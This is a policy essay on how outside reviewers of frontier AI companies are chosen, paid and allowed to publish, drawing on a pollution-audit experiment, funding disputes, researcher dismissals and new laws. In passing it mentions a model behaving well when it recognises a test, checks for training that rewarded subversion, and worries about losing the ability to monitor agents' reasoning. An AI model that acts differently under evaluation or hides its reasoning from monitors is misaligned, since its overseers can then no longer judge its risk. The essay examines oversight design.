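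Leniency can make a clean report much less informative. In the earlier example of a test that catches 70% of serious flaws, one clean result reduced the risk of such a flaw from 20% to 7%. If the reviewer turned half of its bad findings into clean reports to please the developer, the risk after a clean report would be 14%. The reviewer may still tell the developer about every flaw in private, so leniency can make reports less credible without reducing detection.

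But an engineer can check someone else's pollution reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same pipe ten days later. There is no comparable way to check a reviewer's conclusion that a model poses a low risk, and two honest reviewers could disagree after seeing the same evidence. A regulator therefore couldn't pay reviewers for being right about the risk, and paying them for each flaw they report would encourage them to exaggerate.

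A regulator could have a second team rerun a random fifth of a reviewer's tests, or include a few models with planted faults among those the reviewer examines. Either check would help to catch a reviewer who skips tests or invents results, but not one who runs every test properly and then words the conclusion too favorably.

Random assignment also needs plenty of reviewers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise, so a lottery might send biologists to inspect training code. A regulator could instead choose the reviewer itself, or draw one at random from a short list of those qualified for the job.

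The plants changed their behaviour in response to the auditors' reports because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI company will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

We can't use the 29% figure to estimate how often AI reviewers mislead people, because most of them publish under their own names and would suffer if others found they had made up results. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors with a reputation to protect have better incentives, but based on recent American experience, they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

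Independent reviewers can be fooled too. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters properly on those days, much as a model can behave well when it recognises a test.

### Who pays the AI reviewers?

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, though it uses free access and computing credits from them. CNBC (2026) reports that METR was unpaid for its work on the Hugging Face break-in, and that by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Transluce and its staff are also taking no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, but OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing equipment and workspace.

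Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The two companies also set up a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than an evaluation fee if Faculty's findings upset Anthropic.

Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of the fraud that eventually destroyed Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to argue that assessors should not depend financially on AI companies.

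A group of evaluators argued in an open letter in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. More than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Nonprofit evaluators would benefit from a rule that kept out large consulting firms, but the Andersen case is still a good reason for the rule.

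Anthropic defends paying Accenture by saying that the work is important and urgent, but it also says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared pool.

Reviewers can have conflicts of interest that don't involve a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded reviewers, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A reviewer hoping to be bought by a developer would have far more at stake than a consultant's fee, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it isn't in that position. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about individual assessors who own shares in an AI company or later take a job at one.

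OpenAI screens Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest and for security and confidentiality problems. This screening could keep out someone with a financial interest in a rival, but it also lets the company under review reject individual reviewers.

Unpaid reviewers still depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this risk affected their decisions about what to write and redact. They stood by their findings, but the incentive is similar to that of a Gujarat auditor hoping for another year's work, even though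 METR took no fee.

### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors instead of the companies doing so. A company might contribute 0.05% of what it spends on building general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

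This resembles the Gujarat scheme in paying reviewers centrally and not letting companies choose them. It has no equivalent of the engineers' repeat visits, which may have been just as important. A shared fund also can't force a company to give reviewers access. A developer that could refuse any reviewer it disliked would still have considerable influence over who got the work.

Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor after a set period, so that it doesn't become too attached to one company. But each new assessor has to learn how the company works from the beginning. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated jobs. Examining a frontier developer is complicated, so replacing assessors every year would probably waste much of what they had learned.

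### Who decides what the public can read?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

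Anthropic told Reuters that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

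The terms that OpenAI's reviewers announced in November are broadly consistent with OpenAI's reply. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

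That right is valuable because readers treat a conclusion differently when they know some of the evidence is missing. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no sign of training that rewarded subversion, and adds that OpenAI had it remove the results of two of its five tests. Readers couldn't tell what the missing results were, but they would know not to treat the other three as all the evidence. METR's November report on Anthropic included a similar warning.

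Apollo has less freedom to publish what OpenAI employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The engineer could be mistaken, so requiring a second source is reasonable. But Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI would then know that someone had spoken to Apollo. If only a few employees work on the system, OpenAI could probably guess who it was.

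Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one of them. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in an internal model, OpenAI can fix it and the committee can ask questions, but the public may not hear about it.

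Even a reviewer with the final say can be influenced by a developer's comments. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. A developer that knows the facts can correct mistakes this way, but readers can't tell how many of the changes made the report more accurate and how many only softened it.

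### The developers' case for confidentiality

Leaked details of training methods or weak safeguards could help rivals and criminals, so companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Confidentiality can also make deeper reviews possible, because a company that expected reviewers to publish everything they saw would show them much less. Without it, METR might never have seen Anthropic's private risk report.

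Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators were also discussing whether company employees should watch embedded reviewers as they work, and whether to bar reviewers embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But employees might be less candid with a colleague watching, and there are too few experienced reviewers for each developer to have its own. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently haven't barred whole organisations from working with more than one developer.

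A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. No rule can remove that conflict, but METR used one that protected companies' secrets without letting them choose the conclusions. For its report on four companies, METR let each company approve which of its own private facts could appear, but gave none of them approval over the report itself.

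Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators goes further. An inexperienced reviewer may well misunderstand how a model works, but Anthropic doesn't need a veto to correct such mistakes, because a right to comment would be enough.

Somebody also has to settle disputes about what counts as a secret. In Transluce's pilot, a disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives or the Safety and Security Committee, all of whom belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. An outside arbitrator bound by the same confidentiality rules could decide instead, without revealing anything to competitors.

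### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was part of his job, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the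 company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI said its investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

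The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's evidence. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who is also an inconvenient critic. OpenAI's privacy argument is reasonable up to a point, but Korbak complained that the company hadn't given the details even to him.

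The dismissals could make outside review harder whichever account is true. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, it is safest for them to tell reviewers as little as possible. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, and his claim doesn't show how common these fears are. OpenAI could reduce them by giving staff clear written rules, with examples of what they may tell a reviewer.

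The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, since METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Korbak remained critical, saying on X that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", Boise State Public Radio reports.

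### What the rules require

Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice requires independent assessment in certain situations. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The developer chooses the evaluator. It doesn't need an independent evaluator if its model is similar to another that is already known to be safe enough, or if it searches properly and can't find anyone qualified. The developer sends its full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which is closer to the Gujarat arrangement because the developer doesn't choose them.

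The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so the company again chooses its reviewer. Reuters points out that the one-page document doesn't explain how to carry out the reviews. Publication therefore depends on what the company and its reviewer agree. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said its four November agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

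California has gone further towards regulating the reviewers. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed the model behind these organisations, in which a government licenses them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive told CNBC that without government oversight, reviewers might start approving everything to keep the companies' business. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills.

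A licence or a place on a register can keep out unqualified reviewers, but it doesn't stop a company from picking the most lenient one that qualifies. Gujarat already certified its auditors when they were falsely passing 29% of readings. An earlier California law requires large developers to disclose publicly how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model for catastrophic risks, but a company can comply by saying that they took no part.

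A similar proposal is before Congress. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and its main provisions include independent verification organisations. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports that part of the bill.

Governments can also restrict who reviews a model. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to models before release for safety tests.

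California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. A state that sues a company can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents, and the company doesn't choose who reads them for the state.
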